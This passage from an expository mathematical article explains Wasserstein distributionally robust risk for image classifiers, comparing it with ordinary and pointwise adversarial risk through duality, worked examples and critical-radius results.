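# Wasserstein distributionally robust risk: between average loss and worst-case loss

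## The risks being compared and the distance between distributions

Wasserstein distributionally robust risk measures a predictive model's average loss on the worst distribution near the expected one. "Near" refers to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The idea comes from operations research, where researchers used it for problems such as portfolio choice. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have applied it to neural networks, especially image classifiers, whose predictions can change when a picture is altered too slightly for anyone to notice. This section compares it with two better-known risks, the average loss on unaltered data and the average loss when an adversary alters every input as harmfully as a fixed limit allows.

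### Two scores for a classifier

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns a label. The data are pairs $(x,y)$ drawn from a distribution $P$, where $y$ is the correct label for $x$. A loss $\ell(x,y)$ measures how wrong the classifier is on each pair. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Gradient-based training cannot use the zero-one loss because it is flat almost everywhere. Training instead uses a smooth surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label).

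The ordinary risk is the average loss under $P$:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(x,y)].$$

Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so in practice a finite dataset takes its place and the expectation becomes an average over examples.

A low ordinary risk says little about inputs slightly off the data. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, reproduce the standard illustration, in which imperceptible noise turns a correctly recognised panda into a "gibbon". The pointwise adversarial risk builds such changes into the score. Fix a distance between inputs, commonly the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change, and a limit $\varepsilon$. Then

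$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x',y)\Big].$$

Under zero-one loss, an input counts as an error if any point within $\varepsilon$ of it gets the wrong label. The supremum is inside the average, so the adversary can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$, but moving one input less does not let it move another farther. The distributional score relaxes this restriction.

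### Moving probability from one place to another

We need a distance between distributions to say which ones are near $P$. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) picture two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, as piles of sand. A transport plan specifies how to reshape the first pile into the second by giving, for each origin, the share of its sand that goes to each destination. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs (origin, destination) whose origins, taken alone, follow $P$ and whose destinations follow $Q$. It is also called a coupling.

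Suppose $P$ puts a third of its mass on each of the points 0, 1 and 2, and $Q$ puts a third on each of 1, 2 and 3. One plan for turning $P$ into $Q$ shifts every mass one step to the right. Another leaves the masses at 1 and 2 in place and moves the mass at 0 to 3. Which plan gives the smaller total depends on how we add up the distances.

| Plan | Distances moved | Average | Root of average square | Maximum |
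|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift all three by one step | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry 0 to 3, leave the rest | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan when one averages the $p$-th power of the distance and takes the $p$-th root at the end:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 1\le p<\infty,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all transport plans from $P$ to $Q$. For $p=\infty$ the average gives way to a maximum: $W_\infty(P,Q)$ is the smallest number $r$ such that plans exist which move no mass further than $r$, or than any hair's breadth above it. In the example all these distances equal 1. At $p=1$ the two plans tie, and at any higher order the even shift wins. With finitely many points of mass, as Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*,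 point out, finding the best plan is the classical transportation problem of linear programming. The unknowns are the amounts shipped from each origin to each destination, and the constraints say that every origin empties and every destination fills.

The order $p$ controls how heavily a transport plan is penalized for moving a little mass a long way. If a plan moves one percent of the mass a distance of 10 and leaves the rest in place, the penalty is $0.01\times 10 = 0.1$ at order 1, $\sqrt{0.01\times 100}=1$ at order 2, and 10 at order $\infty$. In general, moving a fraction $m$ of the mass a distance $D$ gives a penalty of $m^{1/p}D$. Kuhn and colleagues prove in their survey that $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ rises and tends to $W_\infty$, which depends only on the longest distance moved, regardless of how much mass moves that far.

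For a classifier the points being moved are labelled inputs, and something has to stop the labels from moving too. If relabelling had a small finite price, an adversary could leave a picture of a cat untouched, call it a dog, and collect a loss of 1 from a classifier that had made no mistake. The resulting score would mix robustness with tolerance of mislabelled data. The usual remedy, which Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, and Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, both adopt, is an infinite price for any change of label. In the second paper's notation,

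$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\ne y'\}.$$

Any plan of finite cost then keeps each unit of mass within its own class. Every distribution at finite distance from $P$ therefore has the same class proportions as $P$, so this version of the distance cannot account for a world in which dogs have become more common. Sinha and colleagues suggest also assigning infinite cost to changes outside a small region of an image, if an attacker could reach only that region. Bai and colleagues note that a different distance would be appropriate in regression, where the label is a number and may itself be noisy.

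Keeping the original label makes sense for small changes to an input but less sense for large ones, since a cat picture changed enough to show a dog is still labelled "cat". *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) distinguishes two conventions. "Constant-in-the-ball" risk keeps the original label, while "exact-in-the-ball" risk compares the prediction with the true label of the altered input. Some classifier can have zero adversarial risk under the exact convention, but even the best classifier may have positive risk under the constant one, because inputs of different classes can lie within reach of each other. Both $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ above and the distributional risk with an infinite label price keep the original label.

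### The Wasserstein ball and its worst-case risk

The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all distributions $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$. The distributionally robust risk is the largest average loss over that set:

$$R_p(\varepsilon)=\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(x,y)].$$

Under zero-one loss, one minus this quantity is the robust accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct under the worst distribution in the ball.

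For finite $p$, the radius limits an average of the perturbation sizes, so the adversary can divide this budget unevenly among the inputs. This helps the adversary because, as Bai and colleagues explain, images close to the classifier's decision boundary need only a small perturbation, which leaves more of the budget for images further away. Because $W_p$ grows with $p$, balls of a given radius shrink as the order rises, so $R_1(\varepsilon)\ge R_2(\varepsilon)\ge\dots\ge R_\infty(\varepsilon)$.

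The order $p$ can even determine whether the risk is finite. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes orders below 2 for squared loss because the robust risk is then infinite. Moving a fraction $m$ of the data a distance $D$ uses the whole budget when $mD^p=\varepsilon^p$. For large $D$, the squared loss on that fraction grows like $D^2$, so the average loss rises by roughly $mD^2=\varepsilon^pD^{2-p}$. If $p<2$, this grows without limit as $D$ increases, even though the fraction being moved shrinks. Classifiers mostly don't have this problem, because zero-one loss cannot exceed 1 and images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 cannot be moved arbitrarily far.

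Different papers can measure the radius in different units. Sinha and colleagues bound the average transport cost without taking a root, and their usual cost is a squared distance. A radius of 0.04 in their convention is therefore a radius of 0.2 in $W_2$.

### Why transport rather than likelihood ratios

Wasserstein distance is only one way to say that two distributions are close. A large family of alternatives, the $\phi$-divergences, compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same point. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for distributions on a discrete set is

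$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_j Q_j\log\frac{Q_j}{P_j}.$$

If $Q$ puts any mass on a point where $P$ has none, the ratio is infinite, and so is the divergence. A Kullback-Leibler ball around a dataset of a thousand photographs therefore contains only reweightings of those photographs. A reweighting might double the weight of the blurred ones, but a distribution that puts any weight on a copy with one pixel changed lies outside the ball, whatever its radius. In Wasserstein distance, moving a photograph's weight to that copy changes the distribution very little. This difference is decisive here because adversarial examples are by definition inputs that the dataset does not contain.

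The choice of distance also matters for sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, consider a true distribution with a density, which gives no mass to any single point. A Kullback-Leibler ball around a finite sample then contains the true distribution with probability zero, however large the sample, while a Wasserstein ball of suitable radius contains it with high probability.

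Some divergences do let mass reach new points. The Burg entropy, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with its two arguments swapped, lets a certain amount of probability move anywhere. Gao and Kleywegt object that this amount depends only on the radius, not on how extreme the destination is. Total variation distance behaves similarly. It is a transport distance that treats every move as equally large, so shifting a picture by one grey level counts as much as replacing it with noise.

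An example from Gao and Kleywegt shows what goes wrong when a distance between distributions ignores the distance between points. They compare a photograph, a low-contrast version of it, and a version so dark that most detail is lost, each represented by its histogram of grey levels from 0 to 255. The decision maker has only the low-contrast version and wants a ball around its histogram that includes the original but excludes the dark image. In Kullback-Leibler divergence, the original is at 5.05 and the dark image at 2.33, so any ball large enough to include the original also includes the dark image. In $W_1$, the original is at 30.7 and the dark image at 84.0, so a radius between the two gives the desired ball. The divergence fails here because it compares the histograms level by level, without accounting for the fact that grey level 100 is close to 101.

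Sinha and colleagues say that divergences work well when the set of possible inputs is fixed and only the frequencies are uncertain. But *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds no strong theoretical connection between divergences and ordinary adversarial training, while it proves close links for Wasserstein balls.

### From operations research to neural networks

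Gaspard Monge posed the optimal transport problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942. Planning for the worst distribution in a set goes back to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, and researchers later turned to sets of distributions close to a reference distribution. Pflug and Wozabal first used a transport distance to define such sets in 2007, for choosing investment portfolios with finitely many possible returns. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn then showed that for many loss functions the worst case over a Wasserstein ball reduces to a finite convex program, which standard software can solve.

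In that tradition, the centre of the ball is a sample and the radius represents estimation error. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) motivate this approach by the "optimizer's curse", in which a decision tuned to one sample performs better on that sample than on fresh data. Guarding against nearby distributions offsets this optimism. Statisticians arrived at the same worst-case risk through learning theory. Lee and Raginsky, as described in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, asked when a learner can minimise this risk from data and how the answer depends on the complexity of the function class.

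In 2017, two groups working in parallel extended this approach to neural networks. Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, connected the distributional risk with the pointwise adversarial risk. Sinha and colleagues replaced the hard limit set by the radius with a penalty on transport, which made training tractable for smooth networks. The radius could now also be interpreted as an attacker's perturbation budget. A single radius may have to cover both the gap between sample and population and an attack on top of it, but deciding how large it should be requires different evidence for each.

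### How far the risk moves, and what a bound on it promises

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the ball contains only $P$, so $R_p(\varepsilon)$ is the ordinary risk. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that, without a label constraint, a ball with a radius as large as the greatest distance between any two points contains every distribution concentrated on a single point. The problem then becomes classical robust optimization, which minimizes the loss in the worst possible outcome. If labels are held fixed, a ball this large lets the mass of each class move to the worst input for that class. Under zero-one loss, the risk is then 1 for any classifier that doesn't always predict the same label.

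A pointwise attack moves no input further than $\varepsilon$, so the distribution it produces already lies in the ball. Staib and Jegelka conclude that $R_p(\varepsilon)\ge R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$ for every order $p$, with equality at $p=\infty$. For finite $p$ and equal radius, the distributional risk is therefore not a compromise between average loss and pointwise worst-case loss. Any interpolation between the two has to come from varying the radius, and it depends on how quickly the risk rises from its value at radius zero.

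The other question is what a guarantee means. A bound on $R_p(\varepsilon)$ limits the average loss under a distribution chosen by an adversary. Much work on robustness instead fixes a noise distribution and requires, for instance, that the prediction stay correct for all but a fraction $\rho$ of the noisy versions of a given input. This guarantee applies to one input at a time, and the perturbation is random rather than adversarial.

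## How the risk grows with the radius: exact results

Computing $R_p(\varepsilon)$ directly from its definition would require searching infinitely many distributions for the worst one. A duality theorem replaces that search with a minimization over a single number, which acts as a penalty on moving probability. We can then calculate exactly how the risk grows with the radius, from the ordinary risk up to the largest attainable loss.

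### The duality theorem

For every finite order $p\ge 1$ and every radius $\varepsilon>0$,

$$R_p(\varepsilon)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(x',y)-\lambda\, d(x,x')^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Only inputs move here, since the infinite price on relabelling keeps $y$ fixed.

Imagine an adversary who can move inputs without a budget limit but incurs a penalty, per unit of mass, of $\lambda$ times the $p$-th power of the distance moved. The adversary can then treat each input separately, moving it to the point $x'$ where the loss minus the penalty is largest, or leaving it in place if no move raises the loss by more than the penalty. The expectation is the average of the resulting loss minus the penalty, and $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ is the penalty for using the whole budget. At the minimizing $\lambda$, the adversary can do no better than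 use exactly $\varepsilon^p$ on average, or possibly less if $\lambda$ is zero.

One half of the theorem takes a single line. Take any $Q$ in the ball and a transport plan $\pi$ from $P$ to $Q$ whose average cost is at most $\varepsilon^p$. For any $\lambda\ge0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(x',y)]+\lambda\big(\varepsilon^p-\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(x,x')^p]\big)\;\le\;\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(x',y)-\lambda d(x,x')^p\big)\Big].$$

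The first inequality adds the unused budget times the multiplier, which is never negative. The second lets each input move to its own best destination. So any nonnegative multiplier gives an upper bound on the risk.

The other half of the duality, that some $\lambda$ makes the bound exact, used to require advanced mathematical tools. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive it from the shape of the risk curve. Write $B=\varepsilon^p$ for the budget and take one near-worst plan for a budget $B_1$ and another for $B_2$. Apply the first plan to half of every input's mass and the second to the other half. This mixture stays within the budget $(B_1+B_2)/2$ and its loss is the average of the two losses, so the risk at the midpoint is at least the average of the risks at the ends. The risk is therefore concave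 in $B$, and a concave curve lies below its tangents. Let $\lambda$ be the slope of the tangent at $B$. This tangent meets the vertical axis at the largest value of (risk at $B'$) $-\lambda B'$ over all budgets $B'$, which is the most loss the adversary can achieve after subtracting $\lambda$ per unit of budget used. Adding $\lambda B$ gives the tangent's height at $B$, which equals the risk there, and this is the duality formula. The optimal $\lambda$ is therefore the extra loss that the adversary gets per additional unit of $\varepsilon^p$.

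For finitely many possible inputs, *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) derives the order-1 formula from linear programming. The variables are the amounts of mass moved from each point to each other point. Each origin's supply constraint has a multiplier, and the transport budget has another, $\lambda$. Eliminating the supply multipliers leaves the inner supremum in the formula.

### What the theorem assumes

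The theorem holds under weak assumptions. Gao and Kleywegt proved it for every finite order and any centre $P$ with a finite $p$-th moment, on any complete and separable metric space. They required the loss to be upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. Zhang and colleagues later removed this requirement. They assume that the loss is measurable, that its average under $P$ is not minus infinity, that the transport cost is zero when a point does not move, and that an "interchangeability principle" holds. Under this principle, choosing the best destination separately for each input and then averaging gives the same value as choosing one best transport plan for all inputs. They prove that the principle is necessary as well as sufficient, and that it holds for $W_p$ on the spaces Gao and Kleywegt considered.

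Nothing in this list requires a convex or smooth loss, so the general theorem covers the zero-one loss of a deep network without any change. The convex program of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn required a loss built from finitely many concave pieces, which rules out most neural networks. But the general theorem doesn't make the risk easy to compute. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) states that the problem reduces to one scalar variable provided that one can evaluate the average of the inner supremum. For a deep network, finding that supremum is a hard search over images, and the method of Sinha and colleagues avoids the difficulty by fixing $\lambda$ at a high value during training.

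Kuhn and colleagues derive a corresponding dual for $\phi$-divergences. A Kullback-Leibler ball only reweights the data, so its dual has no inner search over $x'$ and uses the loss only at the original inputs.

### The two ends of the price range

When the penalty for moving an input is very high, no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, so the supremum is $\ell(x,y)$ and its average is the ordinary risk. When the penalty is zero, the supremum is the largest loss that any input with label $y$ can produce. As the radius grows, the optimal penalty falls or stays the same.

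As the radius shrinks to zero, the robust risk does not always approach the ordinary risk, and this matters for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues put all of $P$ at the point 0 and set the loss to 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The risk is then 0 at radius zero but 1 at every positive radius, because an arbitrarily short move raises the loss to 1, however heavily distance is penalized. For a classifier, this corresponds to correctly classified inputs with errors arbitrarily close by. If almost every correctly classified input is some positive distance from the nearest error, the robust risk does approach the ordinary risk.

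Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. At order 1, setting $\lambda=L$ ensures that moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty for moving it, so the supremum is $\ell(x,y)$ and the formula yields $R_1(\varepsilon)\le R+L\varepsilon$. Gao and Kleywegt derive the same inequality by a different method. It also holds at higher orders, because their balls are smaller. Zero-one loss has no such $L$ because it jumps from 0 to 1, so its risk can grow much faster.

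### Concave in the budget, though not always in the radius

For each fixed $\lambda$, the quantity inside the minimum is a straight line in $\varepsilon^p$. The risk is the minimum of these lines, so it is concave in $\varepsilon^p$. Doubling the budget $\varepsilon^p$ therefore at most doubles the rise above the ordinary risk.

Concavity also gives a lower bound. If the risk reaches its ceiling $M$ at radius $\varepsilon_c$, the curve lies on or above the chord between its two ends:

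$$R_p(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;R+(M-R)\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_c}\Big)^p,\qquad 0\le\varepsilon\le\varepsilon_c.$$

*A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to the lowest robust risk that any decision can achieve. This value is a minimum of concave curves, so it is also concave in the radius. Solving the problem at only two radii, zero and the diameter of the space, therefore gives a lower bound at every radius in between.

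The risk can curve upward as a function of $\varepsilon$ itself. Suppose that every input is correctly classified and lies at the same distance $D$ from the nearest error. A budget of $\varepsilon^p$ is then enough to move a fraction $(\varepsilon/D)^p$ of the mass into error, and that fraction is the error rate. It grows linearly in $\varepsilon$ at order 1 and quadratically at order 2, so at order 2 a small radius has almost no effect. How fast the risk grows at first depends on how the data lie around the decision boundary and can't be determined from concavity alone.

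A concave curve is continuous away from its left end, so for finite $p$ and positive radius it makes no difference whether the ball includes distributions at exactly the distance $\varepsilon$. At $p=\infty$ the limit applies to each move separately rather than to an average over all moves, and Zhang and colleagues show that the risk can jump. In the equal-distance case, the risk is 0 for every radius below $D$ and 1 for every radius of at least $D$.

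### What a worst-case distribution looks like

In any worst-case distribution, the mass from each input $x$ sits at points $x'$ that maximize $\ell(x',y)-\lambda^*d(x,x')^p$, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier. If each input has only one such point, the worst case moves every input to its point, which may be where it already is. But an input may have two maximizers, one near and one far. Moving all tied inputs to the near points may leave some of the budget unused, while moving them all to the far points may exceed it. Gao and Kleywegt build a worst-case distribution by mixing the two plans in whatever proportion uses up the budget.

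With a finite dataset of $N$ inputs, the adversary needs to split the mass of at most one of them. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, give a short argument for losses made of concave pieces. Once the candidate destinations for every input are fixed, the only unknowns are the shares of mass sent to each. These shares solve a linear program with $N+1$ constraints: each input's shares must add up to one, which gives $N$ constraints, and the total transport cost must stay within the budget. Such a program has an optimal solution with no more nonzero shares than constraints. Every input needs at least one nonzero share, so at most one input can have two.

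Chen and colleagues trace the bound from $N+3$ points in 2012 to $N+2$ in 2017 and then to Gao and Kleywegt's $N+1$, and they add a fast algorithm for finding such a distribution. The algorithm assigns each input its own share of the budget and searches for the right $\lambda$ by bisection. Raising $\lambda$ never increases how much of the budget the adversary uses, so if the adversary exceeds the budget, $\lambda$ is too low.

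A worst-case distribution need not exist when inputs can move without limit. Gao and Kleywegt give an example on the half-line with all the mass initially at 0, order 1, and the loss $\max(0,\xi-a)$ for some $a>0$. Moving a small share $m$ of the mass to $\varepsilon/m$ uses the whole budget and gives an average loss of $\varepsilon-am$. This average loss approaches $\varepsilon$ as $m$ shrinks but never reaches it.

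### The cheapest attack under zero-one loss

With zero-one loss, all that matters about a correctly classified input is how far it is from trouble. Let $D(x,y)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong when the label is $y$, so that $D=0$ for an input it already gets wrong. Moving an input gains at most 1 and costs at least $\lambda D^p$, so the inner supremum is $\max\{0,\,1-\lambda D^p\}$ and

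$$R_p(\varepsilon)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max\{0,\,1-\lambda D^p\}\big]\Big\}.$$

The price now translates into a reach. An input is worth moving exactly when $D<\lambda^{-1/p}$.

Nam Ho-Nguyen and Stephen Wright, in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, turn this formula back into a plan of attack for finite data. Let input $i$ have probability $p_i$ and distance $D_i$, and let $v_i$ be the mass that the adversary moves from it into error. Linear-programming duality gives

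$$\max_{v}\ \sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i D_i^p\,v_i\le\varepsilon^p,\qquad 0\le v_i\le p_i.$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which a sack of limited capacity is filled with goods that can be divided. Here the capacity is the adversary's budget. Every input adds the same value per unit of mass moved, but inputs farther from an error use more of the budget. The adversary therefore does best by starting with the inputs nearest to an error, moving each one just far enough, and continuing outwards until the budget runs out. The budget may cover only part of the last input's mass, in which case only that input is split.

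Suppose a classifier is tested on ten images, each with probability 0.1. It already gets one wrong, and the other nine lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9 from the nearest error. Take order 1 and radius 0.05. Moving the nearest image uses $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ of the 0.05 budget, and moving the next uses 0.02, which leaves 0.02. Moving the image at distance 0.3 would take 0.03, so the adversary moves only two thirds of its mass. In the worst-case distribution, that image appears moved the full distance two thirds of the time and unaltered one third of the time. The error rate rises from 10% to $0.1+0.1+0.1+0.067$, or 36.7%.

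The last image determines the multiplier $\lambda=1/0.3$, at which moving that image gives the adversary zero net gain. The formula then gives $\lambda\varepsilon=0.167$ for the budget plus one tenth of $1+\tfrac23+\tfrac13$ for the average net gain, which is again 36.7%. At order 2 the same radius raises the error much less. The budget is 0.0025. Moving the nearest image uses 0.001 of it, and the rest is enough to move a mass of 0.0375 from the second, so the error rate is 23.75%. The pointwise adversary with $\varepsilon=0.05$ can't cause an error on any of the nine images, so the error stays at 10%.

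### The link to conditional value at risk

We can also ask how large a budget the adversary needs to push the error rate up to a given level $\rho$. It has to move the fraction $\rho$ of inputs that lie closest to an error, which costs $\rho$ times the average of $D^p$ over that fraction. Finance has a name for an average taken over only the worst outcomes, the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Here the bad outcomes are short distances. For $0<\rho<1$, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that

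$$R_p(\varepsilon)\le\rho\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\rho\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(D^p)\ge\varepsilon^p,$$

with no restriction to finite data. They also prove that the classifiers with the smallest worst-case error $\rho$ at a given radius are exactly those that maximize this conditional value at risk.

So the distributional risk depends on how far inputs are from an error, while the pointwise risk only counts those within $\varepsilon$ of one. Suppose two classifiers each have 5% of their inputs within $\varepsilon$ of an error, but the first classifier's are just inside that limit and the second's almost touch the boundary. Their pointwise risks are equal. If their other inputs are equally placed, the second classifier has the higher distributional risk at small enough radii, because its vulnerable inputs don't have to move as far to become errors.

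On finite data, when the radius is small enough, the adversary's budget can't move the full weight of even one correctly classified input across the decision boundary. The whole budget then goes to the nearest such input, at distance $\eta$, and the risk is exactly $R+(\varepsilon/\eta)^p$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright conclude that minimizing the distributional risk at such a radius picks, among the classifiers with the fewest errors, the one with the largest margin $\eta$. By contrast, when the data can be separated, every classifier with a margin above $\varepsilon$ has a pointwise risk of zero, however large its margin. With $n$ equally weighted examples and order 1, the result for the distributional risk requires a radius less than $1/n$ of the best margin, which for 50,000 training images is a fifty-thousandth of that distance. The result therefore shows which classifiers the risk favors as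 the radius shrinks, but doesn't help in choosing a radius.

### A worked example: distances spread evenly

A continuous example shows the whole curve at once. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on $P$ and the distances $D$ are uniform on $[0,1]$, so that a fraction $r$ of the inputs lies within $r$ of the boundary. The greedy adversary moves every input closer than some $r$. This costs

$$\int_0^r u^p\,du=\frac{r^{p+1}}{p+1},$$

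and the budget runs out when the cost equals $\varepsilon^p$. The error rate is the fraction moved, which is $r$ itself:

$$R_p(\varepsilon)=\big((p+1)\,\varepsilon^p\big)^{1/(p+1)},$$

up to the radius at which this reaches 1. As $p$ grows the formula tends to $\varepsilon$, the error rate under the pointwise attack.

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=4$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
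| 0.01 | 14.1% | 6.7% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 0.04 | 28.3% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 4% |
| 0.08 | 40.0% | 26.8% | 18.3% | 8% |
| 0.16 | 56.6% | 42.5% | 31.8% | 16% |
| 0.32 | 80.0% | 67.5% | 55.5% | 32% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 90.9% | 79.2% | 50% |
| Radius at which the error reaches 100% | 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.669 | 1 |

In the row for 0.08, the order-1 adversary moves 40% of the inputs by an average of 0.2 each, which uses the whole radius because $0.4\times0.2=0.08$. The farthest input moves 0.4, five times the radius. This is possible because order 1 limits only the average distance over all inputs, and 60% of them don't move at all while those next to the boundary barely move. Order 2 gives long moves more weight, so the farthest move drops to 0.268. At $p=\infty$ the limit applies to each input separately, so the farthest move is 0.08.

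We can check the first figure, 40%, using the multiplier $\lambda$. An input at distance 0.4 has zero net gain when $\lambda=1/0.4=2.5$. At this value, the budget contributes $2.5\times0.08=0.2$ and the average net gain is $\int_0^{0.4}(1-2.5u)\,du=0.2$, for a total of 0.4.

The greedy attack moves exactly those inputs that a pointwise adversary with limit $r$ could have pushed into error. Under zero-one loss, and if no single distance $r$ has positive probability, this gives $R_p(\varepsilon)=R_{\mathrm{adv}}(r)$ for a reach $r$ that is at least $\varepsilon$. A $W_1$ ball of radius 0.08 is as damaging here as a pointwise attack of size 0.4. Reducing the $W_1$ risk to 8%, the risk under a pointwise attack of size 0.08, would require shrinking the ball to a radius of 0.0032. At order 2 the matching radius is about 0.013. This conversion between radii depends on the classifier through the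 distribution of $D$.

That dependence is strong. If all the inputs are instead at distance 0.5, the average distance stays the same, but the error at radius 0.08 becomes 16% for $p=1$, 2.6% for $p=2$ and zero for $p=\infty$. For $p=1$, both classifiers reach 100% error at radius 0.5, but the second classifier's error rises linearly, which is the lowest curve that concavity allows between the same endpoints.

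### The critical radius

The last row of the table contains critical radii. For zero-one loss the critical radius is the cost of moving everything, expressed as a distance:

$$\varepsilon_c=\big(\mathbb{E}_P[D^p]\big)^{1/p}.$$

Zhang and colleagues note that from that radius on, no error rate below 100% can be guaranteed over the whole ball. In the uniform example, the radius is $\varepsilon_c=(p+1)^{-1/p}$, which equals 0.5, 0.577 and 0.669 for $p=1$, 2 and 4. The optimal dual variable has then fallen to zero, because increasing the radius further cannot raise the worst-case risk.

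Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, define the critical radius for a whole class $\mathcal F$ of losses, such as those of all networks with a given architecture:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{crit}}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\Big[\min\big\{c(\xi,\zeta):\zeta\in\arg\max f\big\}\Big].$$

For each loss $f$, they compute the average cost of moving a data point $\xi$ to the nearest point where $f$ is largest, then take the smallest of these averages over the class. Their radius is in units of cost, so when $c=d^p$, its $p$-th root is comparable to $\varepsilon$. They assume continuous losses on a compact space, which excludes zero-one loss, but the knapsack argument gives the same kind of threshold for that loss.

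Because $\rho_{\mathrm{crit}}$ is an infimum, it is the radius at which the first member of the class reaches its ceiling, and other members may still be below theirs. For example, a class might contain the uniform classifier above and a better one whose distances are uniform on $[0,2]$. At order 1 and radius 0.08, their risks are 40% and 28.3%. At 0.5, the critical radius for the pair, the risks are 100% and 70.7%, so the better classifier still has the lower risk. From a radius of 1 onwards, both risks are 100% and can't be used to rank the classifiers.

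Past the critical radius, each model's risk is its largest loss anywhere (with fixed labels, the largest loss for each class, averaged over the classes). With a surrogate loss, this maximum differs from model to model, so the scores can still differ, but they no longer depend on the data or on how well the model fits it. For this reason, Le and Malick call the critical radius a degeneracy threshold and describe their own guarantees as vacuous beyond it. The threshold usually comes later for cross-entropy than for zero-one loss, because zero-one loss reaches its maximum at any misclassified point, while cross-entropy reaches it only where the network is most confidently wrong, which may be far from the data.

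Distributional risk can be misleading at radii well below the critical one. Suppose two classes are equally common and a classifier always gives the same label. It is wrong on half of the data, and perturbations change neither its output nor the true labels, so its distributional risk is 50% at every radius. The uniform classifier makes no errors on $P$, but at order 1 its risk reaches 50% at a radius of 0.125, a quarter of its critical radius. Beyond that radius, the constant classifier has the lower distributional risk, so anyone choosing by that measure would prefer it.

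## When the distributional risk equals the pointwise adversarial risk

At $p=\infty$ the limit $\varepsilon$ applies to every move separately, so the adversary can't save on one input to spend more on another. The distributional risk then equals the pointwise adversarial risk:

$$R_\infty(\varepsilon)=R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon).$$

### Why the two risks are equal

If a distribution $Q$ is in the $W_\infty$ ball, then by definition, for every $n$, some transport plan turns $P$ into $Q$ with no move longer than $\varepsilon+1/n$. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* removes the extra $1/n$ by compactness, since a subsequence of these plans converges to a plan $\pi$ whose moves are all at most $\varepsilon$. Under $\pi$, each altered input $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of its original input $x$, so its loss is at most the largest loss within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.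 Averaging over the data gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$.

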